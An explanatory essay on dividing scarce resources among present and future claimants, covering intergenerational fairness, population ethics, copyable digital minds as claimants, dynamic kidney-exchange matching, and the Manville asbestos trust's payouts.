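An allocator that must be efficient can still fully meet one of the two conditions for all generations. It can avoid domination by giving everyone a bundle worth the same at fixed prices, or treat equals equally by giving each generation a bundle it finds exactly as good as a common reference bundle. But the other condition can then fail badly, even between neighbouring generations.

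Alternatively, the allocator can keep both conditions in full between each generation and the next, and accept that generations further apart may be very unequal. Piacquadio shows that this is always possible in his model with a finite horizon. In one version, if two neighbouring generations swapped bundles, both would gain, both would lose or both would be indifferent.

Piacquadio suggests that equality between neighbouring generations may be easier to put into practice, because people can compare themselves with the generation next to them. It is hard to persuade people to accept less than their parents had on the grounds that someone with similar tastes in the distant future will do equally well. But distant generations have nobody present to object, so political ease is a weak reason to let them bear the inequality. As a partial safeguard, Piacquadio requires the rule to work the same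 way if the order of the generations is reversed, so that it has no built-in bias towards earlier or later generations.

### Lives that overlap

In that model, each generation is gone before the next one arrives. Real generations overlap, and people can help their parents and get help from their children. *No-Envy and Efficiency in an Overlapping Generation Model*, an early draft, models this case by assuming that everyone lives for two periods. Each period has one young person, one old person and one unit of a good that can't be stored.

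Suppose Vera and Wim can use the good only when they are old, while Xenia and Yusuf can use it only when they are young.

| Period | Old person | Young person | Who can use the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vera | Wim | Vera |
| 2 | Wim | Xenia | Wim and Xenia |
| 3 | Xenia | Yusuf | Yusuf |

Efficiency requires giving Vera the whole unit in period 1 and Yusuf the whole unit in period 3. Wim has the same tastes as Vera, so equal treatment entitles him to the whole unit in period 2. Xenia is entitled to that same unit because she has the same tastes as Yusuf.

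Isaac and Piacquadio (2015) prove in *Equity and efficiency in an overlapping generation model* that this kind of conflict is general. They propose a weaker standard, the equal-split guarantee, which requires that everyone find their lifetime bundle at least as good as an equal division of the resources. With one young and one old person, an equal division gives each person half a unit in each period of life. Wim and Xenia can therefore have half a unit each in period 2, while Vera and Yusuf each have a whole unit. This wastes nothing, and everyone does at least as well as under the equal division.

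Vera and Yusuf do better only because their neighbours had no use for the good at the time. The university cluster had a similar surplus because people needed different things. The equal-split guarantee protects everyone's minimum but doesn't determine who should get the rest. In their 2012 version, Isaac and Piacquadio show that an allocator can find an efficient plan by maximising a discounted total among the plans that meet the guarantee, so discounting affects only how the allocator divides the surplus.

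The guarantee also limits inequality. In the example, half of anybody's bundle contains at most half a unit in each period, which is no more than an equal division. So nobody can prefer half of someone else's bundle to their own. This limit weakens as generations get larger. With 1,000 people in each generation, it ensures only that nobody prefers a two-thousandth of someone else's bundle to their own.

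### If the future is finite

If the number of generations is known and finite, an allocator can add up everyone's welfare with equal weight. This method satisfies finite anonymity and the Pareto condition, is continuous, and gives every plan a score, so the theorems of Diamond, Basu and Mitra, Zame and Lauwers no longer apply. Piacquadio's conflict remains because it needs only four generations. The conflict between Wim and Xenia also remains.

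Whether there is a last generation can also change which plans are efficient. Suppose young people get 0.8 units each and old people get 0.2, but everyone would prefer 0.5 in each period of life. If the future is endless, the allocator can move 0.3 units from the young to the old in every period. The people who are old now gain at once, and everyone after them gets the balance they prefer. If the world ends, the last young person gives up 0.3 units and never reaches old age to get them back. The original plan is therefore efficient if the future is finite, but not if it is endless.

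Nobody knows how many generations there will be, and the number can determine which plan to choose. Plan B, which gives the first generation 3 units and each later one 5, has a lower total than plan A for the first seven generations, an equal total after eight, and a higher total from the ninth onwards. An allocator that adds up welfare over the next 150 years will choose A, and one that adds it up over 300 years will choose B. Either allocator gives zero weight to people who live after its cut-off date, which is a steeper discount than 2 percent a year.

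## Whether people who do not exist yet have claims

A town takes its water from an aquifer that never refills, and its council must decide how much to leave in the ground. Zara, who is 30, will move to the town next year. Amir will be born in two years in a city that the decision doesn't affect and will move to the town as a child. Bea will be born in the town in 2150 if the council chooses one plan, but will never be born if it chooses another.

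Zara's claim is the easiest to defend. She is alive, she will need water, and the council can make her life worse. The council may not know her name, but that doesn't defeat her claim, just as people waiting at a food van's last stop can have a claim to food without the driver knowing who they are. To deny her a share, the council needs some other reason, such as that the present residents paid for the well. Amir and Bea don't exist, and some philosophers think this alone prevents them from having any right to the water.

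### The argument from non-existence

Richard De George argued in 1981 that future generations can't now have anything, including rights, because they don't exist now. Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, sets out the two premises of this reasoning, that only someone who exists can have a right and that future people don't exist. Ruth Macklin held that even if certain people will exist, their rights don't exist until they do. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek applied the argument to a bomb set to explode in 200 years. They accepted that it would harm people but denied that it would violate their rights, because those people didn't exist when the bomb was planted.

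The usual reply is that Amir has no rights today but will have them once he is alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, these rights will be based on the interests he has then, and people can already act in ways that will violate them. *On Future Generations' Future Rights* (Gosseries, 2008) examines this idea.

An example with a shorter delay shows why the reply is persuasive. Suppose someone plants a bomb that explodes six years later and kills two children, aged five and seven. If De George's argument is right, the bomber violated only the older child's rights. But both children were alive when the bomb killed them, and it is hard to see why the younger one's date of birth should matter.

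Griffith goes further and defends eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are equally real. On this view Amir exists, but at a later time. Griffith thinks this helps explain how Amir's right can create a duty now, since it could hardly create one if no real person held it. Philosophers disagree about eternalism, but the simpler reply requires only that Amir will exist.

De George, Beckerman and Pasek also argue that nobody can have a right to something that no longer exists. If Billy destroys a toy, Tommy may have a right to compensation but not to that toy. By the same reasoning, Amir can't have a right to water that the town uses up before he is born. Griffith replies that the right depends on whether the people with the duty can still fulfil it, and today the water is still in the ground. Otherwise the council could escape its obligation to Amir by emptying the aquifer.

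Some philosophers exclude people in the distant future for a different reason. They think that to have a right, a person must be able to demand that others respect it or release them from it, and Bea will never have that power over today's council. But infants can't demand or waive anything either. Under a competing view, the interest theory, a right only has to protect its holder's interests, so infants and Bea can both have rights. The council doesn't need to know who Bea is, since anyone living in 2150 will need water.

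### When the decision changes who is born

In Bea's case, the council's choice also affects who will be born. If the council lets people use the water freely, the town will grow quickly, and people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times than they otherwise would. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission estimate that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. After a century of one water policy, everyone in the town could be someone who would not have existed under another.

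Suppose that if the council depletes the aquifer, Bea will be born and have 20 litres of water a day. If it saves water, Carl will be born instead and have 100 litres. Bea's life is hard but worth living. She can't say that depletion made her worse off, because she would never have existed without it. Carl can't complain either, because he never exists if the aquifer is depleted. Depletion seems clearly worse, even though it is worse for nobody.

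This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit developed most fully. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers, 2018) contrasts it with giving defective toys to a friend who plans to have a child. The gift doesn't affect which child is born, so the child would have been better off without it. Amir is in that child's position, but Meijers points out that most members of future generations are in Bea's.

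One answer is that depletion is worse because people's lives in 2150 will go less well, whoever those people are. Parfit supported this impersonal view by comparing two medical programmes that would prevent the same disability in equally many children. One treats fetuses during pregnancy. The other treats women before pregnancy and asks them to delay conception for two months. Cancelling the first would make particular children worse off, while cancelling the second would change which children are born. Parfit thought the two programmes equally worth funding.

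The impersonal view gives the council a reason to save water, but it doesn't show that the council owes anything to Bea. Someone who thinks fairness is about what people owe one another may want an answer that shows the council owes her something.

On the threshold view, people can harm Bea by causing her to live below a minimum standard, even if she would otherwise not have existed. If the minimum is 50 litres a day, the council harms her by leaving her 20. She may be glad to be alive and still have a complaint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues. But if depletion left her 60 litres, she would have no complaint on this view, even though Carl could have had 100.

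The threshold view also misses some ordinary harms. Stealing a rich man's car harms him even if he stays far above any minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore discusses a combined test, under which an act harms someone if it leaves them below the minimum or makes them worse off than they would have been. Zara and Amir can then complain on either ground, but Bea can complain only on the first. This may give the council a stronger reason to protect people who will exist anyway, but Parfit's judgement about the medical programmes rules out such a difference.

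A different approach relies on generations overlapping. The council owes the town's living children enough water to raise children of their own, who will in turn need enough for theirs. *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?* (2025) argues that arguments from overlap can support much of what people think they owe the future, with less need for impersonal reasons. An advantage of these arguments is that each duty is owed to someone alive at the time, so it doesn't matter who will exist in 2150. But Bea's protection depends on every generation in between passing on what it receives.

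### How many people to plan for

The council's choice may also affect how many people will exist. Suppose it divides 100 units of water equally among n people, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. Each person then has a utility of 10/√n, and the total is 10√n. As n grows, the total rises and the average falls.

| People | Share each | Utility each | Total utility | Total after subtracting 1 per person |
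|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | −9,000 |

The allocation in every row is envy-free and wastes no water. As in the earlier choice between three people with 4 units each and four people with 3, envy-freeness can't determine n because it compares only people in the same row.

Maximising Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, doesn't help either, because the choice of unit can decide the result when the number of people varies. If the product is 10 for one person and 625 for four, the rule favours four. If utility is measured in units ten times as large, the products become 1 and 0.0625, and the rule favours one. The choice of unit makes no difference when the number of people is fixed.

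Under the total view, the best population is the one with the greatest total utility, so adding people always improves the outcome in this example. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for a result of this kind, in which a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Dasgupta notes in *Birth and Death* that the total view has long been known to favour large populations when resources are finite. A stronger aversion to inequality lowers the recommended living standard even further.

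The example also assumes that even a tiny share supports a life worth living. If people need 1 unit before their lives are worth living, each person's utility might instead be 1 less than the square root of their share. The total is then 10√n − n, which is highest with 25 people, each with 4 units. So the total view doesn't always recommend adding as many people as possible.

Under the average view, the best population in the table is a single person with all the water. *Population Ethics*, a textbook chapter, points out that almost everyone would prefer the present world of about 8 billion people to a world with only one person, who is slightly happier.

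Critical-level views are a compromise. The allocator subtracts a fixed level from each person's utility and adds up the results, so an extra person improves the outcome only if their utility is above that level. The best number of people is again 25 with a level of 1, as in the last column, and 100 with a level of 0.5. Renström and Spataro, in *The optimum growth rate for population under critical-level utilitarianism*, find a similar pattern in an economy that produces goods and builds up capital. Population grows as fast as possible under the total view and as slowly as possible under the average view, while a suitable critical level gives a rate in between.

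But a critical level can count against creating people whose lives are worth living. With a level of 1, adding 20 people with a utility of 0.5 each lowers the score by 10, while adding one miserable person with a utility of −5 lowers it by only 6. On this view, creating the miserable person is therefore the better choice. Thornley argues that critical-level views can't avoid certain "sadistic" conclusions of this kind, or certain versions of the repugnant conclusion.

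*The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) examines how hard it is to build a consistent theory on the intuition that creating people is neither good nor bad in itself. If adding someone with a utility of 3 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with a utility of 5, then the two additions must be equally good. But the second is better for the person added and no worse for anyone else.

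Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that some lists of intuitions cannot all be satisfied by any one theory, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up. An allocator could instead weight the theories by how likely each is to be right. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this approach increasingly favours the total and critical-level views as the number of lives at stake grows.

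In the table, going from 4 people to 10,000 raises the total by 980 and lowers the average by 4.9. An allocator that gave the total view a 1 percent chance of being right and the average view a 99 percent chance would expect a gain of 9.8 and a loss of 4.85, so it would choose 10,000 people. This calculation assumes that a unit on one theory's scale is comparable to a unit on the other's, which is debatable.

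### Claimants that can be copied

Software, unlike people, can multiply quickly in response to an allocation. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider computer programs that are conscious, or have moral status for some other reason, and can be copied whenever hardware is available. If these programs had the same claim as humans to an equal basic income, copying them could reduce that income below what a human needs to survive.

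Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units of electricity a day equally. Each person gets 10 units and needs 5 to live, while a digital mind needs only 0.1. If one resident makes 900 copies of a digital mind, there are 1,000 claimants and an equal share is 1 unit. The humans can't live on that, but the copies can, and the resident could keep copying until there were 10,000 claimants with 0.1 units each. Equal division therefore rewards whoever creates the most claimants. Checking identities works against false accounts, but it doesn't help if every copy is a genuine claimant.

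Giving priority to whoever benefits most would make matters worse for the humans, because the electricity that keeps one person alive for a day could keep 50 digital minds running. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas, that one digital mind might have a stronger claim than a human and that many digital minds might outweigh humans by their numbers. The distinction matters in theory, but here the number of digital minds is enough to make equal division fail.

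Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules people would accept if humans could reproduce as fast as digital minds could be copied. They suggest that creators might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or that a government might issue a limited number of permits to reproduce. They also suggest that creators might have to share their vote with their copies.

Copies that share their creator's vote could also share its resources, and Duru already treats an AI agent and its helpers as one claimant. But if the resident in the example had to split 10 units with 900 copies, each would get about 0.011, far less than it needs, and the copies would suffer for a decision they didn't make. A bond avoids this because it applies before the copies exist. A resident who keeps 5 units to live on could support at most 50 copies with the other 5.

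Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise for a much richer world, giving digital minds 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. They think this could be nearly ideal for both, because digital minds might create enormous wealth. The compromise wouldn't work with a fixed supply like the one in the example, where 100 people would have to share 0.1 units.

### Inequality between people who never meet

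Even if Bea has a claim to some water, she may not have a claim to as much as people have today. That depends partly on whether inequality between people whose lives never overlap is unfair.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, separates two reasons for objecting to inequality. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Their view naturally covers everyone who ever lives, so on this view it is bad that Inca peasants were worse off than people are now. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from unjust treatment. Nobody today can do anything for the Incas, so deontic egalitarians see no injustice to correct.

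The telic view can have strange results. Suppose a million people in the past had 10 units of welfare each, and two people alive today have 40 and 60. Raising the worse-off person to 60 closes the gap between the living, but it widens the gap between that person and each of the million dead by 20 units. If inequality is the sum of these gaps, equality counts against helping the worse-off person.

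Telic egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value, which a gain in welfare can outweigh. *Incas and Aliens* defends their view by separating two objections, that it has no basis and that it has odd implications, and argues that each is less persuasive on its own. Still, most people would expect equality itself to favour the poorer person here, not merely to be outweighed.

Stefansson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, considers two generations that will be equally well off unless the earlier one accepts a slight loss that hugely benefits the later one. Most people would presumably approve of this investment, although it creates a large inequality.

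Relational egalitarians care about whether people treat each other as equals, and object to unequal wealth mainly because it lets some people dominate or humiliate others. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025), in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?*, argue that these reasons don't support equal shares between generations that never overlap. Someone born after today's residents have died can't feel shame in front of them or compete with them for jobs. Today's residents have power over that person because they live earlier, so equal wealth wouldn't remove it.

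One objection is that each generation overlaps with the next, so equality between neighbouring generations might lead to equality between everyone. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns reply that relational equality allows small differences, which can add up. If each generation is 10 percent richer than the one before, people will be nearly eleven times as rich after 25 generations.

Another objection is that people who can't interact have no relationship that could be equal or unequal. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns answer that people living now continually and predictably affect later people's important interests. They conclude that present decisions must consider and protect those interests, for example through constitutional rules or an official who represents future people.

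They also say that no authority distributes goods directly to both present and future generations. This is less convincing for the council because it controls a single stock that both will need. Parfit describes a view on which publicly owned goods should be divided equally by default when nobody has a special claim to them. If that view applies across time, the council needs a reason to leave Bea less than an equal share, even if she never meets anyone who had more.

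### The size of the reserve

Suppose the aquifer holds 1,200 units. The town has 100 residents, and it expects 100 newcomers like Zara, 100 like Amir and 100 people in 2150 whose identities depend on the plan. The people in 2150 could survive on expensive imported water, but each needs 2 units from the aquifer for a decent standard of living.

| Who has a claim | Share of each present resident | Total held back | Held back for each person in 2150 |
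|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 6 | 600 | 0 |
| Also people who will exist whatever the council does | 4 | 800 | 0 |
| Also people in 2150, but only to the 2-unit minimum | 3.33 | 867 | 2 |
| Everyone, equally | 3 | 900 | 3 |

Rejecting the non-existence argument adds 200 units to the reserve, and accepting a minimum for people in 2150 adds another 67. Going from a minimum to full equality adds only 33. The council in this example can therefore settle most of the reserve's size without deciding whether inequality across time is unfair.

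John Rawls's principle of just savings suggests that the reserve should have a target. Under this principle, generations save until just institutions are secure, and after that they need only preserve them. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns's argument applies more to who controls the reserve than to its size, because a council that can empty it at any time still has unchecked power over Bea.

None of these calculations works if the size of the reserve determines how many people will live in the town. At 2 units each, 200 units can support at most 100 people in 2150. A council that accepts the total view might plan for a larger population with less water per person, while one that accepts the average view might plan for a smaller population with more water per person. If the newcomers are digital copies, the council can require a bond from whoever makes them, so that copying doesn't leave less of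 the reserve for everyone else.

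## How long to wait before committing

The town council had to choose a plan long before most of the people it would affect had arrived. Other allocators can wait for more claimants before deciding. Delay may reveal a better use for a scarce good, but it also makes everyone already present wait, and some of them may leave or die in the meantime.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in kidney exchange. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible, and two such pairs can sometimes swap donors. Unlike patients waiting for kidneys from deceased donors, each of these patients brings a donor, so a patient who arrives later may be the swap partner that a current patient needs. Burq (2019), in *Dynamic Matching Algorithms*, explains that the operations in a swap must happen at the same time, because a donor could otherwise back out once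 their own patient had a kidney.

Suppose Abel and Bruna can swap donors today, which would give two transplants. Cleo, who can swap only with Abel, and Dev, who can swap only with Bruna, may arrive together tomorrow. If Abel and Bruna wait and the others come, there can be four transplants. But if Abel and Bruna each have a 10 percent chance of becoming too ill for a transplant overnight, waiting gives more transplants on average only if the chance that Cleo and Dev will come is above about 19 percent. If the allocator could predict perfectly each evening who would be too ill by morning, it could arrange the swap that night when necessary and wait otherwise, without losing any transplants.

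### Waiting until someone is about to leave

Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan (2014), in *Dynamic Matching Market Design*, study this choice in a large market:

1. People arrive at random, with an average of m arrivals per period.
2. Each person can stay for a random length of time, one period on average. Someone who has just arrived is as likely to leave in the next moment as someone who has waited for a long time.
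3. Any two people are compatible with probability d/m. If the allocator matched nobody, each person would have about d compatible partners in the pool.
4. When the allocator matches two compatible people, both leave. Anyone whose time runs out first leaves unmatched.

A "greedy" allocator tries to match each person on arrival. A "patient" one waits until someone is about to leave, then tries to match them with a random compatible partner. In one example, 1,000 people arrive per period and any two have a 1 in 50 chance of being compatible. Over 1,000 periods, at least 23,800 of about a million people leave unmatched under the greedy rule, compared with at most 23 under the patient rule.

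The difference comes from the number of people waiting. Under the greedy rule, the pool settles at about 33 people, because a newcomer then has a roughly even chance of finding a partner. No two people in the pool are compatible, since the allocator would already have matched any pair that was. Anyone whose time runs out therefore leaves unmatched, which happens to about 33 people per period.

Under the patient rule, about 500 people are waiting at any time. The chance that none of them is compatible with a person about to leave is 0.98<sup>500</sup>, or about 1 in 24,000.

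Akbarpour and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the allocator tries to match each person both at a random moment and when they are about to leave. The table applies their formulas to the example, assuming the random attempt comes after one period on average.

| Rule | People who leave unmatched, per 1,000 arrivals | Average wait, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | About 33 | 0.03 |
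| Compromise | At most 3.4 | 0.25 |
| Patient | At most 0.023 | 0.5 |

In general, the greedy rule loses between 1/(2d + 1) and (ln 2)/d of all arrivals, while the patient rule loses at most e<sup>−d/2</sup>/2. The patient rule's losses therefore shrink much faster as d increases, which happens when people are compatible with more partners.

### The value of knowing who will leave

The patient rule works only if the allocator can tell who is about to leave. Otherwise, it can't wait to match people until just before they go. It could keep a large pool and lose many people whose time runs out, or keep a small one in which newcomers have few possible partners. Akbarpour and colleagues prove that no rule without this information can lose less than 1/(2d + 1) of arrivals, so the greedy rule is close to the best available. Their published paper, *Thickness and Information in Dynamic Matching Markets*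 (2020), reaches the same conclusion. Knowing who is about to leave also doesn't help an allocator that never waits, because nobody in its pool has a compatible partner there.

People may know better than the allocator when they will leave, but they could lie about it to get a match sooner. Akbarpour and colleagues propose that the allocator try once to match anyone who says they are about to leave, and never try again if it fails. In a large market, people who aren't too impatient then have little to gain by lying. This works only if people can't see who is in the pool, because someone who knew that a compatible partner was waiting would gain by claiming to be about to leave.

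The greedy rule's losses also depend on how soon people leave. With the random stays in this model, about 5 percent of people can stay for no more than a twentieth of a period, and most of the people the greedy rule loses leave very soon after arriving. Bäumler, Bullinger and colleagues (2022) show in *Superiority of Instantaneous Decisions in Thin Dynamic Matching Markets* that if everyone stays for at least one period, the greedy rule loses at most e<sup>−d/(2 ln 2)</sup> of arrivals in a large market, which is less than one person in a million when d is 20. If everyone stays for at least half a period, it loses at most about 740 in a million for the same d.

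Bäumler and colleagues suggest that an entry or cancellation fee could discourage people from leaving early. That might work for a trading platform, but a fee can't stop a patient from becoming too ill for surgery.

### Easy and hard matches

In these models, everyone is equally easy to match when they arrive, but kidney patients are not. A patient with type O blood generally needs an O donor, so a pair with an O patient and an A donor is hard to match. Two such pairs can't help each other, because neither has an O donor. A pair with an A patient and an O donor is much easier to match but also rarer, since many A patients can take their own O donor's kidney and never join an exchange.

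In *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets*, Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack divide pairs into two types. Easy pairs can match with either type, while hard pairs can match only with easy ones. Using data from American exchanges, they estimate that about 233 hard pairs arrive for every 100 easy ones, so at most 43 percent of hard pairs can ever match.

In a large market, matching pairs as soon as they arrive reaches this limit. Many hard pairs are always waiting, so an easy pair almost certainly finds a compatible hard pair on arrival. Waiting can't increase the number of matches, because there are too few easy pairs, not too few hard ones.

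They tested this on records of 1,881 pairs from the National Kidney Registry, an American exchange where about one pair joins each day. They drew new arrivals from these records and used blood and tissue data to check who could swap with whom. Unmatched pairs left after 360 days on average. The table shows the results for one arrival a day.

| When the registry matches pairs | Pairs that find a match | Average time in the pool |
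|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 42.0% | 209 days |
| Every 7 days | 41.6% | 210 days |
| Every 30 days | 40.2% | 215 days |
| Every 60 days | 38.6% | 221 days |
| Only when a pair is about to leave | 43.0% | 283 days |

Matching in batches did worse on both measures. Waiting until a pair was about to leave produced slightly more matches, but Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack treat that rule as a theoretical benchmark, since doctors generally can't predict when a patient will become too ill for a transplant.

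These simulations allowed only swaps between two pairs. Ashlagi, Bingaman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of match-run frequencies on the number of transplants and waiting times*, also included donors who have no patient of their own and can start a chain of transplants. They simulated the Alliance for Paired Donation, which serves many hospitals, and Methodist San Antonio, which runs exchanges within a single centre. They repeatedly drew patients and donors from each registry's records, at its historical arrival and departure rates. Longer intervals between matching runs didn't increase the total number of transplants for either registry.

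Registries follow very different schedules. American ones gradually moved from monthly to daily matching, partly because they compete with one another, and some practitioners feared that daily matching would reduce the number of transplants. Programmes in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands have matched only every three or four months. The simulations suggest that the American change did little harm and that the longer intervals may prevent some patients from getting a transplant.

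### Why the results differ

The two groups make different assumptions about how a market grows. In Akbarpour and colleagues' model, doubling the number of arrivals halves the chance that any two people are compatible, so nobody has more possible partners in a larger market. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack keep that chance fixed, so growth gives people extra partners they could otherwise get only by waiting. When they let the chance shrink in proportion as the market grew in their simulations, waiting until departure again produced more matches and longer waits.

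Whether batching helps also depends on the balance between people who are easy to match and people who are hard to match. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack constructed a case in which it does help. Equal numbers of easy and hard people arrive, all the easy ones are compatible with each other, and an easy and a hard person have only a 2 percent chance of being compatible. A greedy allocator often matches two easy people, each of whom could have been matched with a hard one later. With two arrivals a day, matching every two days raises the number of matches by about 2.6 percent. The advantage disappears as the market grows or as hard people become more numerous, because an easy newcomer then nearly always finds a hard partner at once.

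The groups also measure success differently. Akbarpour and colleagues compare how many people leave unmatched, which the patient rule reduces from 23,800 to 23, a factor of more than 1,000. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack compare each person's chance of a match and time spent waiting. In the same example, the patient rule raises the chance of a match from about 97 percent to nearly 100 percent, and the average wait from 0.03 to 0.5 periods.

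The two groups' advice for a kidney exchange differs less than these comparisons suggest. If the registry can't predict who is about to leave, both groups' results favour matching at once or almost at once.

### Waiting for a better partner

So far, we have assumed that all compatible partners are equally good. When some matches are better than others, a short wait can improve the quality of matches even if it doesn't increase their number. *Optimal dynamic matching* (Baccara, Lee and Yariv, 2020) studies people who arrive one after another and can either accept a poor match or wait for a better one. The best rule makes good matches immediately and lets people without a good match accumulate up to a fixed limit. People who decide for themselves behave similarly, but their queues are longer than is best for the group.

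Suppose an agency assigns tutors to pupils, and one maths tutor becomes free each month. A pupil gains 5 units of benefit by waiting for a maths tutor instead of accepting another tutor now, but loses 1 unit for each month of waiting. Pupils will join the queue if the wait is no more than five months, so in a busy town about five are always waiting. Each month one pupil gains 5 units and the five who are waiting lose 5 in total, so the queue produces no net benefit. If the agency allowed only two pupils to wait, just as many would get maths tutors, and the net benefit would be 3 units a month. Pupils who join a long queue consider their own wait but not the longer wait they cause for those who join after them.

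The agency shouldn't reduce the queue to zero, since a tutor might then become free when nobody is waiting. But a limit on the queue excludes some pupils who would rather wait, so the group benefits partly by making those pupils worse off.

### Who bears the delay

An average wait can hide large differences. The table shows the predictions of Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack's two-type model for a large market in which unmatched pairs can stay for an average of 360 days.

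| Rule | Easy pairs: share matched, average wait | Hard pairs: share matched, average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Match on arrival | 100%, 0 days | 43%, 205 days |
| Match every 30 days | 96%, 15 days | 41%, 212 days |
| Match only at departure | 100%, 0 days | 43%, 360 days |

Under the last rule, only the hard pairs wait longer, and they gain nothing from it. Easy pairs still leave almost immediately, because there is always a hard pair that is about to leave and needs a partner.

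The registry data don't support practitioners' worry that fast matching would harm the patients who are hardest to match. In the simulation with one arrival a day, each of the 1,881 pairs had a shorter average wait when the registry matched on arrival than when it waited until departure. Most pairs were about as likely to be matched under either rule, and hard-to-match pairs seemed to do slightly better with immediate matching.

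Matching pairs immediately still leaves a large inequality, since easy pairs are more than twice as likely to find a match. Delaying the easy pairs to make waits more equal would hurt the hard ones, because some easy pairs would leave before helping anyone. A better approach is to give hard pairs priority whenever the allocator has a choice of partners. Ashlagi, Bingaman and colleagues found that priority was more effective than matching less often at getting transplants for highly sensitised patients, whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys. *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* also lists priority for these patients and the frequency of matching among the areas that need attention.

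When two patients compete for the same donor, giving priority to the one who is harder to match makes the other wait. There is good reason to accept this, because the patient who is easier to match can expect another chance soon, while the other may not get one. The reason is weaker if the patient who has to wait is about to become too ill for a transplant.

### The price of an extra match

An allocator can compare rules by how much extra waiting each additional match requires. In the National Kidney Registry simulation, waiting until departure gives ten more matches per 1,000 pairs but keeps each pair in the pool for 74 more days on average. That is 74,000 extra days for ten matches, or about 20 years of waiting per additional match. In the example from Akbarpour and colleagues, the patient rule requires about 14 periods of extra waiting per additional match. If a period is a year, the two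 figures are similar, although one group recommends waiting and the other doesn't.

The compromise rule in that example requires only about seven periods of waiting per additional match. Switching from it to the full patient rule saves at most 3.4 more people per 1,000 and requires more than 70 periods of waiting per additional person saved. So even where waiting is worthwhile, most of the benefit comes early, and an allocator has little reason to hold everyone until the last moment.

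Whether waiting seven periods is worthwhile depends on what people lose in the meantime. Traders who can use what they have until a swap is arranged may lose very little. Kidney patients often spend the time on dialysis, and a transplant may work less well if it comes later. A carpooling platform that holds requests for a minute to find a better route delays passengers only slightly, but they may cancel. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack cite a ride-sharing study by Liu and colleagues in which waiting improved the average match but reduced the number of matches.

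A registry can also find more partners for its patients by recruiting more pairs, which shortens waits. In the registry simulations, going from one arrival every four days to one a day raised the share of pairs that found a match from 34 to 42 percent and cut the average time in the pool from 237 to 209 days. Merging two registries is a quick way to grow, but *On Matching and Thickness in Heterogeneous Dynamic Markets* (2016) finds that when registries have different mixes of easy-to-match and hard-to-match pairs, a merger may not shorten waits for both. Patients in one registry could wait longer so that patients in the other wait less.

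## How well future claimants have been counted and protected

A compensation fund for people made ill by a product or a disaster has to start paying before it knows how many claims will come, because the first people to fall ill need money before the others do. Asbestos is an extreme case, because its diseases usually appear decades after a person breathes in the fibres. The funds' records show how accurate their forecasts were and who bore the cost of the errors.

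The first asbestos fund has the longest record. Johns-Manville, then the largest American producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. In November 1988 the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust took over the company's liability for asbestos injuries, along with most of its shares and the proceeds of its insurance. From then on, injured people could claim only from the trust.

### A forecast that failed within two years

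In 1986, the trust's designers estimated that 83,000 to 100,000 people would file claims over its life, which would last into the middle of the 21st century. They expected to pay every claim in full, at an average of $25,000 each. The United States District Court in New York reported in *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995) that the trust had already received more than 140,000 claims by the end of March 1990, and that the 14,000 it settled in 1989 averaged over $40,000.

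The trust paid people in the order they filed, but anyone whose claim it had not processed within 120 days could sue. According to a 2010 overview of asbestos trusts by the research organisation RAND, the trust could also move claims with pending lawsuits to the front of the queue. By the spring of 1990 the trust was a party to more than 90,000 cases, and its legal costs were on course to reach $52 million a year. That summer, judges stopped all payments except to people in urgent medical or financial need.

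By November 1990 the trust had paid $679 million to about 15,700 people, or roughly $43,000 each. It later estimated that under the original rules its money would have run out in 2000, with the first 71,641 claimants paid in full and the other 432,280 receiving nothing. Nobody intended this outcome, but it is close to Walsh's procedure in which the first arrival gets the whole cake.

In 1995 the court approved a settlement that gave everyone still unpaid the same percentage of their claim's value. The trust projected that it could afford 13.6 percent, but the projections were so uncertain that the parties started at 10 percent and planned to make up the difference later. About 11,300 people who had settled or won their cases before November 1990 argued that they were owed the full amount but accepted about 70 percent.

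The planned increase never happened. Lederer (2005), the trust's chief financial officer, testified in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* that the trust halved the share to 5 percent in June 2001 for claims filed after about October 2000. Scarcella and Kelso (2013) put the share at 7.5 percent from the end of 2008 to the end of 2012 in *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts*.

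The table shows what these changes meant for people with mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within two years of diagnosis. The 1995 settlement valued a mesothelioma claim at $200,000, and the trust raised the figure to $350,000 in 2002. The first two rows use the 1995 value as an illustration because the trust negotiated early claims one by one.

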